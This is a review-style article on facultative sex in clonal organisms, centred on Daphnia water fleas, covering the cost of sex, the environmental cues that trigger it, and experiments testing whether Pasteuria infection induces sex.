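# Facultative sex and diversification triggered by stress or infection

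## Organisms that can both clone themselves and reproduce sexually

Facultative sex is the ability of one organism or lineage to reproduce either sexually or asexually. An asexual parent passes on a copy of its own genes, while a sexual offspring develops from an egg and a sperm that each carry a shuffled half of a parent's genes. Many species do both. Plants that set seed also spread by runners, tubers and bulbils, and most fungi and single-celled protists can bud or divide. Species that only clone themselves are rare. Otto (2009), in *The Evolutionary Enigma of Sex*, put them at about 0.1% of named animal species.

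In yeast, some algae, aphids and several other groups, individuals in poor condition are more likely to reproduce sexually than individuals in good condition. Biologists call this condition-dependent sex. When the condition that matters is infection, they call it infection-dependent sex, but it is much less certain that this exists.

Much of the evidence comes from *Daphnia*, a genus of small crustaceans called water fleas that filter algae from ponds and lakes. They reproduce by cyclical parthenogenesis, in which many clonal generations, produced from unfertilised eggs, precede a sexual one. Aphids and some rotifers (microscopic aquatic animals) have the same kind of cycle.

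### A year in one *Daphnia* population

Lake Aegelsee in Switzerland has no fish and a large population of *Daphnia magna*. *Genetic slippage after sex maintains diversity for parasite resistance* (Ameline, Voegtli and colleagues, 2022) uses samples taken from this population every two to four weeks during the active season from 2010 to 2018. The season starts in early April, when only females hatch from resting eggs that lay dormant over winter. Each female comes from a separately fertilised egg, so each has her own genotype.

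The females then clone themselves. According to *Introduction to Daphnia Biology* (Ebert, 2005), a female at 20°C lays her first eggs at five to ten days old and can lay another clutch every three or four days until she dies. The eggs already have two sets of chromosomes and need no fertilization. They develop in a brood chamber on her back, and after about three days she releases the young as small copies of herself. Her daughters soon clone themselves too. All the descendants of one hatchling make up a clone, and over the summer some clones multiply while others die out, so the number of genotypes falls. *Cyclical Parthenogenesis in Daphnia* (Decaestecker, De Meester and Mergeay, 2009) calls this clonal erosion.

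The sexual phase begins with more cloning, as some unfertilised eggs develop into sons. A son can have the same genes as his mother because hormones, not genes, determine sex in *Daphnia*, as *The role of the refractory period in diapause length determination* explains. Meanwhile, some females switch to producing eggs that have a single set of chromosomes and need sperm, usually one from each ovary. After mating, the embryos begin to develop and then stop. Part of the mother's shell hardens around them into a dark case, the ephippium, which she sheds at her next moult. The case usually sinks to the bottom, and the arrested embryos inside, known as resting eggs, can withstand freezing and drying. In Aegelsee, only the resting eggs survive the winter, several million of them, and as far as Ameline and colleagues could establish, no clone lasts from one year to the next.

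That is close to the textbook year, but many populations depart from it. Even in Aegelsee, females drop resting eggs through most of the season, not only at its end. *Density, parasitism, and sexual reproduction are strongly correlated in lake Daphnia populations* (Gowler, Rogalski and colleagues, 2021) reports on a related species in 15 Michigan lakes over three years. Sexual animals appeared there from late September and generally became more common through November, but in some lakes and years the team found none, while other populations turned almost wholly sexual. *Daphnia as a versatile model system in ecology and evolution* (Ebert, 2022) describes populations that are active only in winter, populations that make no resting eggs, and lines that make resting eggs without sex. Those last lines show that dormancy does not always depend on sex.

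### How sex makes new combinations

A water flea, like a human, carries two copies of each chromosome. When it makes sexual eggs or sperm, it shuffles its genes in two ways. In segregation, the two copies separate, and each egg or sperm receives one at random. Recombination shuffles gene variants between chromosomes. In the case most relevant here, the two copies of a chromosome swap matching stretches before they separate.

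Suppose, for example, that one gene comes in variants A and a, that another gene on the same chromosome comes in variants B and b, and that A and B each protect against a different parasite. One clone is AAbb and another is aaBB. Their descendants stay that way as long as they reproduce only by cloning, apart from occasional mutations. If the two clones mate, every egg of the first carries Ab and every sperm of the second carries aB, so all the offspring are AaBb and have both protective variants, whereas each parent had only one.

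One of these AaBb offspring may clone itself through a summer and then reproduce sexually. It has one Ab chromosome and one aB chromosome. With segregation alone, half of its eggs would carry Ab, half would carry aB, and none would carry A and B together. Recombination can put A and B on the same chromosome. If the chromosomes swap between the two genes in 10% of eggs, then 5% of eggs carry AB, 5% carry ab, and 45% carry each of the old combinations. When two such animals mate, one in 400 of their offspring is AABB, or one in 16 if the genes are on different chromosomes. Offspring that are aabb, with no protection at all, are equally common.

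Water fleas in the lake Aegelsee are a real example of two-gene resistance. Every summer they suffer an epidemic of the bacterium *Pasteuria ramosa*, which castrates its host and kills it within six to ten weeks. Ameline, Bourgeois and colleagues (2020), in *A Two-Locus System with Strong Epistasis Underlies Rapid Parasite-Mediated Evolution*, compared the genomes of resistant and susceptible clones and traced most of the difference to two regions on separate chromosomes. The effect of one region depends on which variant the animal has at the other, which geneticists call epistasis. An animal's resistance therefore depends partly on its combination of variants, which sex breaks up.

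### What sex costs

The best-known disadvantage of sexual reproduction is the need to produce males, an argument the biologist John Maynard Smith set out in the 1970s. If every female leaves two offspring that survive to breed, a sexual female leaves one daughter and one son on average, so the number of sexual females stays level. A cloning female leaves two daughters, so her line doubles each generation. If one cloning mutant appears among 1,000 sexual females, her line numbers 1,024 after ten generations and exceeds theirs. The argument assumes that cloned and sexual offspring survive equally well and that sexual mothers put half their resources into sons.

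For a long time nobody had measured this cost directly. Gibson, Delph and Lively (2017), in *The two‐fold cost of sex*, did so with a New Zealand snail that has separate sexual and asexual lineages living side by side. They put 800 young snails into each of 24 outdoor tanks over four years and let them breed once. The asexual share rose from 29% among the parents by a factor of 1.60, to roughly 46%. That looks like less than a doubling, but a lineage doubles its share only while it is rare. If q is the asexual share among parents and q′ the share among offspring, the cost is

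c = q′(1 − q) / [q(1 − q′)]

and the average figures give about 2.1. Fitting the model to all the tanks, Gibson and colleagues estimated 2.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.81 to 2.55. They left infected snails out of the analysis, so the number describes the price of sex before parasites enter the account.

The cost of males depends on the proportion of sons a mother produces. If three quarters of her offspring were daughters, the cost would fall from two to about 1.33. Kobayashi and Hasegawa (2016), in *A female-biased sex ratio reduces the twofold cost of sex*, found a cost below two in thrips, small insects whose sexual strain produces more daughters than sons.

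In *Daphnia*, by contrast, reproductive output falls when females switch from cloning to sex. *Linking Individual Performance to Density‐Dependent Population Dynamics to Understand Temperature‐Mediated Genotype Coexistence* gives a newborn sex ratio of essentially all females at low density, when *Daphnia* is cloning, with more males as density rises. According to Lee, Nah and colleagues (2019), in *Live observation of the oviposition process in Daphnia magna*, a *D. magna* female can produce up to eighty clonal eggs in one brood, but only two resting eggs in an ephippium. The clonal daughters could also lay their own eggs within a couple of weeks, while the resting embryos wait for months.

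The forty-to-one ratio in *Daphnia* combines the effects of sex with those of dormancy, so it doesn't show how much a female loses through sex alone. Eighty is also a maximum, and a resting egg can survive a winter that kills every clonal daughter. The loss depends on the date as well. A female that switches in May gives up several generations of growth, while one that switches just before the lake's population dies off gives up very little.

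An animal also has to find a mate, and it risks disease and predators while doing so. For single-celled organisms, the time sex takes can be a disadvantage in itself. Otto notes that baker's yeast copies itself in about 90 minutes but takes days to reproduce sexually.

The last disadvantage of sex is that it breaks up combinations of genes that worked. Otto compares this to a poker room after a round, where the winners hold cards that go well together and would not agree to shuffle them with a stranger's. An animal that has survived to breed is in a similar position, since its genes have done well together in the conditions it has met so far.

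In Aegelsee this loss is large enough to measure. Ameline and colleagues cloned 60 to 100 animals from each sample and tested whether spores of particular *Pasteuria* strains could attach to them. Resistance to one local strain rose from 49% to 96% within two months at the height of the epidemic. By the following spring it had fallen back near its starting level, and this pattern repeated year after year. To find out why, the team caught newly dropped resting eggs in traps on the lake bed, stored them cold and hatched them the next spring. Eggs laid in late summer by an almost entirely resistant population still produced many susceptible young. Geneticists call such a relapse genetic slippage. The team expected some slippage but was surprised that it was nearly complete, so that eight summers of severe selection had left no lasting rise in resistance.

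### The Red Queen hypothesis

Protection from parasites is one of the main benefits biologists have proposed to offset these large disadvantages. The Red Queen hypothesis is that sex persists because it makes rare genotypes to which coevolving parasites have not yet adapted. A parasite strain that can infect the most common host clone has the most hosts available, so it spreads, and the clone then declines. Hosts with unusual gene combinations escape until they become common themselves. A sexual mother's offspring, unlike clones, are not all vulnerable to the same strain. There is good evidence that hosts and parasites coevolve in this way. Decaestecker and colleagues revived *Daphnia* and its parasite *Pasteuria* from successive layers of pond mud, and found that parasites infected hosts from their own layer better than parasites from earlier or later layers did. It is harder to show that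 this coevolution is enough to maintain sex. Otto points out that in simple models high rates of recombination evolve only if the favoured gene combinations reverse every two to five generations, and that in many simulations of organisms with paired chromosomes, segregation works against sex.

### Three questions about the same switch

The question "Why do water fleas have sex when they are crowded?" can be about the cue for sex, the origin of the response, or its consequences. People often answer one of these questions with evidence about another.

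A cue is a signal an organism responds to, such as crowding, hunger or shortening days. Experiments can determine which cues work. Lee and colleagues used crowding to obtain resting eggs, keeping up to 100 animals in 700 millilitres of water instead of the usual 10 to 20. But a cue that triggers a response need not be the reason the response evolved. Short days predict winter, so a water flea that responds to them has resting eggs ready in time, even though the short days themselves do it no harm.

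The response may have evolved because animals that switched to sex gained new genotypes, or because they gained dormant eggs. These advantages are difficult to separate in *Daphnia* because most species get both at once. Parasites make it especially easy to confuse them. Decaestecker and colleagues discuss cases in which the sexual phase comes before the parasites do. They argue that the main function of sex in these cases is to form dormant stages that keep the population going, rather than to produce better-defended offspring. An observer who saw only that sexual populations suffered less disease could easily mistake resistance for the main function of sex.

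The effects of sex on a population are a separate question, because they may have played no part in the origin of the response. Otto shows that sex can reduce variety, contrary to the usual assumption. In her example, 40% of the gene copies in a population are A, and AA animals do so well that selection leaves a surplus of AA and aa animals and a shortage of Aa. If the survivors clone themselves, the shortage of Aa persists, and the variance in the number of A copies per animal is 0.517. If they mate at random, they produce more Aa offspring and the variance drops to 0.393. In other cases sex adds variety that is not useful, as when Aa is the fittest type and mating recreates the weaker AA and aa.

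The effect of sex on variance has to be measured separately in each population. Ameline and colleagues mention rotifer populations in which variance rose after sex and others in which it fell. In Aegelsee it rose each spring, because the epidemic had removed nearly all the susceptible animals by the end of the previous summer and sex brought them back.

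## The signals that switch organisms from cloning to sex

The signals that switch clonal organisms to sex fall roughly into three groups. Some indicate that a season is coming, as short days do for water fleas. Others are current stresses, such as hunger or heat, which affect most individuals in the same place. The third is an individual's own poor condition, which can lead a weak individual to have sex while a healthy neighbour keeps cloning itself.

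Sex is condition-dependent in the strict sense only when it responds to the individual's own condition. Hadany and Otto (2009), in *Condition-Dependent Sex and the Rate of Adaptation*, call this fitness-associated sex, because less fit individuals have sex at a higher rate than fitter ones. If short days trigger sex throughout a lake's population in the same week, fit and unfit genotypes have sex at the same rate. Hunger is an intermediate case, because it affects every animal but weak ones probably suffer from it sooner. Much of the evidence cited for sex in poor condition actually concerns seasons or hardship that affects the whole population.

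### Crowding, hunger and short days in *Daphnia*

*Sexual reproduction in Daphnia magna requires three stimuli* (Kleiven, Larsson and Hobæk, 1992) describes the best-known experiment on this species. The stimuli were short days, scarce food and chemicals that crowded animals release into the water. According to the summary in *Induction of sexual reproduction in Brachionus plicatilis* (Stelzer and Snell, 2003), any one of the three could make mothers produce sons, but resting eggs usually formed only when all three acted together.

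The difference may arise because a mother who produces sons gives up one brood of daughters, while a clutch of resting eggs yields at most two embryos and requires males to be present already. Each signal is also weak evidence of winter by itself. Algae can run short in June, water fleas can be crowded in May, and the days are short in March. In autumn all three are likely to coincide. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment shows only that the combination matters, not why.

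Laboratories still use the same method. *The expression of circadian clock genes in Daphnia magna diapause* describes cultures that reproduced by cloning, with about 30 adult females in 800 millilitres of water, 16 hours of light a day and plenty of algae. To get sexual eggs, the researchers put more than 50 adults in the same volume, cut the light to 8 hours a day and gave them little food.

Only certain genotypes respond to short days and high density. According to Stelzer and Snell, day length seems to matter more in *Daphnia* from higher latitudes, where the seasons are more predictable. Because of this variation, Santos and Ebert (2023), in *The limits of stress-tolerance for zooplankton resting stages in freshwater ponds*, kept cultures for a year under two combinations of temperature and day length to get resting eggs from 44 genotypes, each from a different population.

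Temperature may reverse the effect of day length. In *Different as night and day*, *D. magna* at 25°C produced a larger share of sons with 12 hours of light or less. Korpelainen had earlier found more sons under 16 hours of light than under 10, at 14 and 19°C. Day length counts as a forecast rather than a stress because, over 21 days in the 25°C experiment, shorter days had no significant effect on survival and only slightly reduced the number of young.

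The type of food can affect whether *Daphnia* make resting eggs, even when food is plentiful. In *Dietary Essential Amino Acids Affect the Reproduction of the Keystone Herbivore Daphnia* (2011), Fink, Pflitsch and Marin kept moderately crowded *D. pulex*, 30 to 50 per litre, with as much algae as they could eat. Animals fed the green alga *Chlamydomonas* often made resting eggs, while those fed another alga, *Cryptomonas*, made none. Adding the amino acids arginine and histidine to the *Chlamydomonas* diet stopped the resting eggs, but adding two others, lysine and threonine, didn't. The two algae contained similar amounts of arginine and histidine, so the explanation can't simply be that *Chlamydomonas* has less of them.

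This clone makes its resting eggs without sex, however, so the experiment is about what triggers dormancy, not sex.

Predators can also trigger the sexual phase. *Predator-induced diapause in Daphnia magna may require two chemical cues* (1999) found that females made resting eggs only when the water held both the scent of fish and chemicals from injured *Daphnia*. They also produced more sons when both cues were present. Of the *Daphnia* signals here, this is the closest to a response to attack, although the responding animals were not themselves injured. The study's explanation is that the response protects the genome while the risk from fish is high. That explanation depends on dormancy and would work just as well if the eggs were clones.

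### From a short day to a son

Biologists understand the production of sons better than the production of sexual eggs. Toyota, Miyakawa and colleagues (2015), in *NMDA receptor activation upstream of methyl farnesoate signaling*, used a strain of *D. pulex* in which day length alone decides the sex of the young. Mothers have only daughters with 14 hours of light a day and only sons with 10. Mothers on long days also have only sons if the researchers add methyl farnesoate, a relative of insect juvenile hormones.

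The team compared gene activity in these three groups. Genes that responded to short days but not to the added hormone might be involved in steps that come before the hormone. They included genes linked to glutamate receptors, proteins through which one nerve cell can excite another. The researchers then gave mothers MK-801, a drug that blocks a type of glutamate receptor called the NMDA receptor. Under short days, the drug sharply reduced the proportion of mothers that had sons, and adding methyl farnesoate restored it. Under long days, drugs that activate glutamate receptors increased the proportion.

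The likely sequence is that short days activate glutamate receptors in the mother, methyl farnesoate signalling increases, and the hormone acts on eggs that are still maturing. The gene *doublesex1* then becomes active in the embryo. How the animal detects short days is still unclear, and about 80% of the candidate genes that Toyota and colleagues found have no known function.

The role of *doublesex1* is better established. Nong, Mohamad Ishak and colleagues (2017), in *Mapping the expression of the sex determining factor Doublesex1 in Daphnia magna*, report that blocking the gene in males gives them female traits in both their reproductive cells and the rest of the body. They also inserted the gene for a red fluorescent protein in front of one copy of *doublesex1*, which silenced that copy and made the tissues where *doublesex1* is normally active glow red. Males with only one working copy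 looked slightly feminine, and the frequency of fertilised sexual eggs was 1.7 times lower in populations of this strain than in normal populations.

The evidence for the hormone is weaker than the pathway diagram suggests. Added methyl farnesoate certainly works on *D. magna* mothers. *A Transgenerational Endocrine Signaling Pathway in Crustacea* reports that it had half its maximum effect at 34 nanomoles per litre, and that pyriproxyfen, an insecticide that mimics juvenile hormone, had half its maximum effect at 0.22 nanomoles per litre. But *Environmental modulation of methyl farnesoate release in two clones of Daphnia pulex* (Bellin, Riboni and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has yet chemically identified methyl farnesoate inside *Daphnia*.

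Bellin and colleagues instead measured the hormone in the water. They found 18.5 to 20 nanograms per litre when each animal had 50 millilitres, but only 11 to 14.5 when each had 10 millilitres. One would expect the opposite if crowding made mothers release more of a hormone that leads them to produce sons. In a second experiment, the release per female was higher under conditions that imitated early spring and in the clone that produced more males.

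The doses that produce sons in the laboratory are also very large. About 50 micrograms per litre gives equal numbers of sons and daughters in *D. magna*, some 2,500 times the highest level that Bellin and colleagues found in the water. The amount in the water may not reflect the amount inside the animal, so these measurements don't rule the hormone out, but Bellin and colleagues stress that its natural role remains unproven.

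### Clones that do not respond

Bellin and colleagues chose their two clones because they react differently to the same treatment. Under crowding, 7.8% of one clone's offspring were sons, and 8.5% of its clutches were resting eggs. After a second generation of crowding, these figures rose to 25.7% and 14%, so a mother's experience seems to affect how strongly her daughters respond. The other clone produced neither sons nor resting eggs in either generation.

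Ebert notes that some genotypes have lost the ability to make males, and others the ability to make eggs that need sperm. A clone that makes no males can still reproduce sexually, because its females can make sexual eggs and mate with males from other clones.

According to *Evolution of sex determination in crustaceans*, crossing one of these male-less clones with a male-producing clone gives nearly equal numbers of the two kinds of offspring. Crossing two male-producing clones gives almost entirely male-producing offspring. A single dominant gene variant would explain both results. A female with the variant has no sons, so she can only have inherited it from her mother and never has more than one copy. She therefore passes it to half of her sexual offspring.

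These clones fail to make sons even when researchers add methyl farnesoate to their water, so they seem unable to detect the hormone or respond to it. *Genetic Variation in Reproductive Investment Across an Ephemerality Gradient in Daphnia pulex* compares two widespread clones, A and C, and A makes far fewer males. When the researchers exposed single females of both clones to the hormone, 40 to 60% of the young were male, compared with 0 to 10% in the controls. Unlike the first clones, clone A can therefore respond to the hormone, and its shortage of sons probably arises at an earlier step.

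Clones therefore have heritable differences in whether and how strongly they respond, which natural selection would need to change the switch. Stelzer (2008) mentions the hypothesis that new, wholly asexual lineages can arise when animals stop responding to the signals that induce sex.

### Aphids respond to long nights

Long nights and cool temperatures trigger sex in aphids, which are often wrongly listed among animals that turn to sex when in poor condition. Throughout spring and summer, aphid females give birth to clonal daughters. As the nights lengthen and the temperature drops in autumn, mothers begin to produce males and egg-laying females, which mate and leave eggs that survive the winter, even below freezing. A well-fed aphid on a healthy plant also makes the switch if the nights are long and cool enough.

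In the 1960s and 1970s, the entomologist A. D. Lees worked out much of the timing of the switch from cloning to sex in the vetch aphid. The aphids responded more to the length of the night than to the length of the day, and they switched when nights were between nine and ten hours long. Lees found that for many weeks after the spring hatch, the aphids don't respond to long nights at all. Without this delay, the long nights of April could trigger a sexual generation just as the season for cloning was starting. The delay would be unnecessary if the aphids used sex to cope with present hardship.

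Crowding and enemies mainly cause aphids to produce winged clones rather than switch to sex. Aphids that keep bumping into their neighbours, or that meet predators such as ladybirds, have more winged daughters, which fly off to start colonies on other plants. This response can be confused with the switch to sex because, in species that change host plants in autumn, some of the forms involved in the sexual phase also have wings.

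The aphid's seasonal response seems to work through the brain and hormones, as it does in water fleas. *Transcriptomic and proteomic analyses of seasonal photoperiodism in the pea aphid* describes changes in genes connected with nerve growth and the release of signals between nerve cells. The review *Sex Determination and Differentiation in Decapod and Cladoceran Crustaceans* lists the pea aphid's change of reproductive mode among the many processes that involve juvenile hormone.

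### Rotifers respond to their own chemical

In the rotifer *Brachionus plicatilis*, the signal is a chemical that the animals release. It builds up in the water as the population grows, and clonal mothers exposed to enough of it begin to have sexual daughters. A sexual daughter makes eggs with a single set of chromosomes. If she mates, her eggs become resting eggs, and if she doesn't, they develop into males. Resting eggs therefore appear at least one generation after the signal.

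John Gilbert proposed in 1963 that a chemical triggers the switch to sex, after he found that a single female of a related species in a small volume of water had sexual offspring at about the same rate as females kept together. It still had to be shown that water from a crowded culture could trigger the switch on its own. One attempt produced less than 1% sexual daughters, from a clone that reached 70% in crowded cultures. Stelzer and Snell later reanalysed those figures with a more suitable test and found no significant difference from the controls.

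Their own experiment began with two 120-litre tanks, each holding 1,000 animals of one clone from a Florida lagoon. They took water from both tanks every day and removed the rotifers and algae with a sieve, a centrifuge and a fine filter. They then gave the water, with fresh algae, to 8 to 10 young females per tank. Each female lived alone in 25 millilitres, a volume in which rotifers normally stay clonal. After two days the researchers collected the daughters and observed what kind of young they had.

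Sexual females first appeared in the tanks at a density of about one animal per ten millilitres. At the peak, they made up 98% of the young females sampled in one tank and 62% in the other. Single females in 25 millilitres of fresh water, which is below that density, had no sexual daughters. Water from the crowded tanks reliably induced sexual daughters from the sixth day on, at up to 51% of the rate in the tanks. When single females lived in one millilitre, at ten times the density where sexual females first appeared, their own chemical could accumulate, and an average of 36% of their daughters were sexual.

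Rotifers don't need to be hungry to switch to sex. Those in the tanks had eaten most of the algae by the end, but the females tested alone had about five times more algae than the early tanks. Earlier studies even suggest that rotifers are less likely to reproduce sexually when food is scarce. They don't need touch either, since the test females never met another adult. In 2006, Snell and colleagues identified the chemical that triggers the switch as a protein.

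Crowding gives rotifers two reasons to switch to sex that don't involve stress. Rotifers find mates by bumping into them, as Stelzer and Snell point out, so sex is more likely to succeed in a dense population. Stelzer also describes crowding, falling food levels and shorter days as cues that conditions will get worse. The response is reversible. In an experiment by Hino and Hirano, mothers went back to having clonal daughters when the researchers replaced the water more often.

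Other rotifers respond to different signals. A form of vitamin E in the diet triggers sex in the genus *Asplanchna*, and day length triggers it in *Notommata*. The signal one animal responds to is therefore a poor guide to what its relatives respond to.

### A parasite that responds to its host's immune system

*Strongyloides ratti*, a nematode worm that lives in the gut of rats, is a better candidate for sex under attack. Only females live in the rat, and they reproduce by cloning. Their young leave in the rat's droppings. Some grow directly into larvae that infect another rat, while others become free-living males and females that mate outside the host and produce infective larvae.

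Gemmill, Viney and Read (1997) found that more of a parasitic worm's young take the sexual route when its rat host has a stronger immune response, and West and colleagues (2001) pursued the same question. Here the host's immune system is attacking the worm, whereas the usual question about infection is whether a host might use sex against its parasites.

Hadany and Otto point out that sex in the worm *S. ratti* involves no switch to a more resistant stage, such as a spore or a seed. The sexual and asexual routes both end in the same kind of infective larva, so dormancy can't explain the switch to sex here, though it could in *Daphnia*.

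The comparison is still imperfect because the sexual route adds a generation outside the host, which takes time and may also increase the number of larvae. A strong immune response could also predict that the present host will soon be unusable. The experiments provide stronger evidence for the worm's response than for the benefit that made it evolve.

### More outcrossing in *C. elegans*

Another nematode, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, also changes how it reproduces after starvation, but it starts from self-fertilisation rather than cloning. Most of these worms are hermaphrodites that fertilise their eggs with their own sperm. This shuffles their genes every generation, but after many generations the two copies of each chromosome are almost identical, so the shuffling produces few new combinations. To combine genes from different lines, a hermaphrodite has to mate with a male, and males are normally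 rare.

Morran and colleagues (2009) starved several strains of worms, forcing them through the dauer stage, a larval form that can survive long periods without food. Males became more common afterwards, but the size of the increase varied by strain. The most responsive strain went from mainly self-fertilising to almost entirely outcrossing.

Two things contributed to the rise. Males survived the dauer stage better than hermaphrodites in some strains, and worms outcrossed more often after leaving it. The first effect would increase outcrossing even if no worm changed its behaviour. So the experiment shows that stress can increase genetic mixing in a population, but it is weak evidence that individual worms switch to outcrossing in response to stress.

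### Starvation and heat in microbes

Starvation triggers sex in baker's yeast and the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas*, two standard examples. Yeast cells with two sets of chromosomes stop dividing when they run out of nitrogen and have no sugar to ferment. They then shuffle their genes and package them into four tough spores. *Chlamydomonas* cells without nitrogen turn into sex cells, which fuse in pairs to form thick-walled resting cells. Both the spores and the resting cells can survive until conditions improve, so it is again hard to separate sex from dormancy.

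Hadany and Otto list similar cases from other groups. Soil fungi have more sex under drought or high salt, and mouse-ear hawkweed, a clonal plant, establishes more young plants from seed in stressful places. Starved bacteria take up DNA from their surroundings, which mixes genes without mating. Hadany and Otto are cautious about this list and say more research is needed on how often stress-related sex has evolved and why.

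Experiments on *Volvox carteri*, a green alga that forms small swimming spheres of cells, help narrow down what the cell responds to. Heat makes these algae sexual. Nedelcu and colleagues (2004) found that heat also roughly doubles the cells' level of reactive oxygen species, molecules that damage DNA and proteins. To separate the two effects, they used antimycin A, a chemical that disrupts the cell's energy supply and raises the level of these molecules without heat. This also activated the genes for sexual development.

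The signal in *Volvox* is therefore partly internal. Many kinds of stress raise reactive oxygen species, so a cell that responds to these molecules doesn't need a separate sensor for each stress. Nedelcu and colleagues suggested that sex may have begun as a response to oxidative damage. Their experiment can't establish this, because it used a present-day species with a complicated sexual cycle.

If internal signals trigger sex, a response to shared stress could also become a response to the individual's own condition. Hadany and Otto argue that an organism needs only some internal gauge of stress for this, and doesn't have to detect which gene variants it carries or compare itself with its neighbours. In a single-celled organism, the gauge could be a molecule whose level changes during starvation. A cell with a faulty gene for using nitrogen, for example, might run short of nitrogen and switch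 to sex in a medium where healthy cells are still dividing. Starving a whole culture can't show whether this happens, because every cell is starving.

### Weak strains of a fungus

Schoustra and colleagues (2010) compared strains of *Aspergillus nidulans*, a mould that makes both clonal and sexual spores, under the same conditions. The strains differed in fitness, and the less fit ones put relatively more into sexual spores. Since the strains shared an environment, temperature or food supply can't explain the difference.

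The result is about the proportion of spores that are sexual, which can rise because a strain makes more sexual spores or because it makes fewer clonal ones. The difference hardly matters for the theory of fitness-associated sex, as long as weak strains produce a larger share of their offspring through sex than strong strains do. But describing the fungus as "turning to sex" could mislead, since a weak strain might just be losing its ability to clone.

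### Telling a forecast from a stress

Experimenters can identify a signal as a forecast by showing that it works without the hardship it predicts. A lamp on a timer can make a well-fed water flea produce male offspring, and filtered water can make a well-fed rotifer produce sexual daughters. A forecast also has to come early, because a female that waited until the pond froze would have no time to produce sons and mate. Santos and Ebert describe organisms as entering dormancy in anticipation of severe conditions, and *Daphnia* populations make resting eggs before the pond dries or freezes.

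Hunger is hard to classify because it harms the animal now and often means that conditions will get worse. Crowding is also hard to classify in *Daphnia* because it can reduce the food for each animal, but the rotifer experiment with filtered water shows that crowding can act purely as information. To show that an individual's own condition matters, researchers have to compare weak and strong individuals in the same environment, as Schoustra and colleagues did. Infected and healthy *Daphnia* from the same pond would allow a similar comparison.

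The table sorts the signals by how they acted in these experiments.

| Organism | Signal | What it brings on | Type of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Daphnia magna* | Short days, scarce food and crowding chemicals together | Sexual resting eggs | Mainly a forecast of a season; scarce food is also a present stress |
| *Daphnia pulex*, one strain | 10 hours of light a day | Sons only | Forecast of a season |
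| *Daphnia magna* | Fish scent with chemicals from injured *Daphnia* | Resting eggs and more sons | Present danger, though the animal itself is unhurt |
| Aphids | Long nights and cool temperatures | Males and egg-laying females | Forecast of a season |
| Aphids | Crowding and enemies | Mainly winged clonal daughters | Present stress, but no switch to sex |
| *Brachionus* rotifers | A protein they release, which builds up in crowded water | Sexual daughters, then males or resting eggs | Forecast of worse conditions, not tied to a date; also a sign that mates are near |
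| *Strongyloides ratti* | The host's immune response | Free-living males and females | Present stress |
| *Caenorhabditis elegans* | Starvation and the dauer stage | More outcrossing, less self-fertilisation | Present stress, but no switch from cloning |
| Yeast and *Chlamydomonas* | Starvation | Sexual spores in yeast; sex cells that fuse in *Chlamydomonas* | Present stress |
| *Volvox carteri* | Heat, acting through reactive oxygen species | Sexual development | Present stress, detected inside the cell |
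| *Aspergillus nidulans* | Low fitness of the strain | A larger share of sexual spores | The individual's own poor condition |

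## Whether infection makes Daphnia reproduce sexually

The best test of whether infection triggers sex in *Daphnia* is to compare infected and healthy animals with the same genotypes in the same environment. A high rate of sex in infected populations is weaker evidence, because epidemics often coincide with crowding or the approach of winter, which trigger sex even without infection.

For sex to work as a defence, any extra sons must also lead to more resting eggs, and the animals that hatch from those eggs must resist parasites better than clones of the same mother would.

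Many of the tests come from one farm pond at Leitholm in the Scottish Borders, where *Daphnia magna* suffers summer epidemics of *Pasteuria*, a bacterium that castrates its host. The bacterium also infects the *Daphnia* in Aegelsee.

### Susceptible clones that have more sex

Mitchell, Read and Little (2004), in *The effect of a pathogen epidemic on the genetic structure*, studied the pond in 2000, when infection reached about 30%. They collected healthy and infected females in August, and healthy females again in October, after the epidemic. They cured the infected ones with an antibiotic so that they could breed again. The experiment used 86 of the resulting clones. After at least two generations in the laboratory, newborn females spent a week in jars, ten to a jar, with 0, 1,000 or 86,000 spores. On day 20 they counted the infected females and the females carrying resting eggs, in more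 than 400 jars at each dose.

The spores made almost no difference to how often the Daphnia reproduced sexually. Of the reproducing females, 20% carried resting eggs in the jars without spores, compared with 19% at both the low and high doses. The confidence intervals all lie between 14% and 23%, so the experiment could have missed a change of a few percentage points but would have detected a doubling.

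Susceptible clones nevertheless reproduced sexually more often than resistant ones. Clones that caught *Pasteuria* more easily at the high dose tended to have a larger share of females with resting eggs (r = 0.27). The correlation was just as strong (r = 0.29) when Mitchell and colleagues counted resting eggs only in the jars with few or no spores.

That correlation could exist without any response to infection. Gowler and colleagues cite the study for the finding that more susceptible genotypes are more likely to "shift" to sexual reproduction, wording that could suggest that disease causes the shift. But suppose that 30% of the females in one clone carry resting eggs whether or not there are spores in the water, that the figure in another clone is always 10%, and that the first clone catches *Pasteuria* more easily. Susceptibility and sex would then be correlated even though no animal had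 responded to infection. A response would be a change within a clone, for example from 30% without spores to 40% with them. If the genotypes differ but do not respond, an epidemic could reduce sexual reproduction in the pond by removing the clones that do it most.

The experiment tests the effect of exposure better than the effect of infection. At the high dose, an average of 77% of the females in each jar became infected, and only 17% could still reproduce, compared with 95% in the controls. Most of the females whose eggs the team could classify had therefore probably escaped infection. Exposure to spores does not seem to make uninfected females switch to sex, but a female in the first days of an infection, before the bacterium castrates her, might. The team also did not count sons.

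The correlation across the 85 clones is also weak. An r of 0.29 means that susceptibility accounts for about 8% of the variation in resting eggs, and even that may reflect little more than a difference between one common type of clone and the rest. About half of the clones had the same variants of the enzymes used as genetic markers, and this common type had fewer infections and fewer resting eggs than the others. Once the team separated it from the rest, the clones within each group no longer differed significantly in how easily they became infected.

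Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the timing of sex could produce such a pattern. *Pasteuria* usually appears some time after the spring hatch. A clone that makes many resting eggs early in the season can therefore leave descendants that survive without being resistant, because they avoid the epidemic as eggs. Selection favours resistance in clones that stay active through the summer, when they are exposed to the parasite.

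### Sex before the epidemic of 2003

In 2003, when Europe had one of its hottest summers on record, infection in the same pond reached 100% of adults. Duncan, Mitchell and Little (2006, *Parasite-mediated selection and the role of sex and diapause in Daphnia*) sampled the population once or twice a month from April to December. Sex peaked in May and June. They saw females with resting eggs only before the epidemic, but saw females with clonal eggs throughout the study.

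The *Daphnia* in the pond had two bouts of sexual reproduction, in which they produced resting eggs. The first came before *Pasteuria* appeared, so infection can't have caused it. The second came just as the parasite was appearing, and Duncan and colleagues left open the possibility that infection had caused some of it. The population was also dense at the time, which could have had the same effect.

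Researchers raised 96 clones to test for a genetic link between sex and susceptibility: 60 from females caught in May and June, some with resting eggs and some reproducing clonally, and 36 from females caught in November. For each clone, they set up three jars of five newborn females and added 100,000 spores to each jar. The November clones were clearly more resistant than the earlier ones, as expected if the epidemic had killed or castrated the most susceptible animals.

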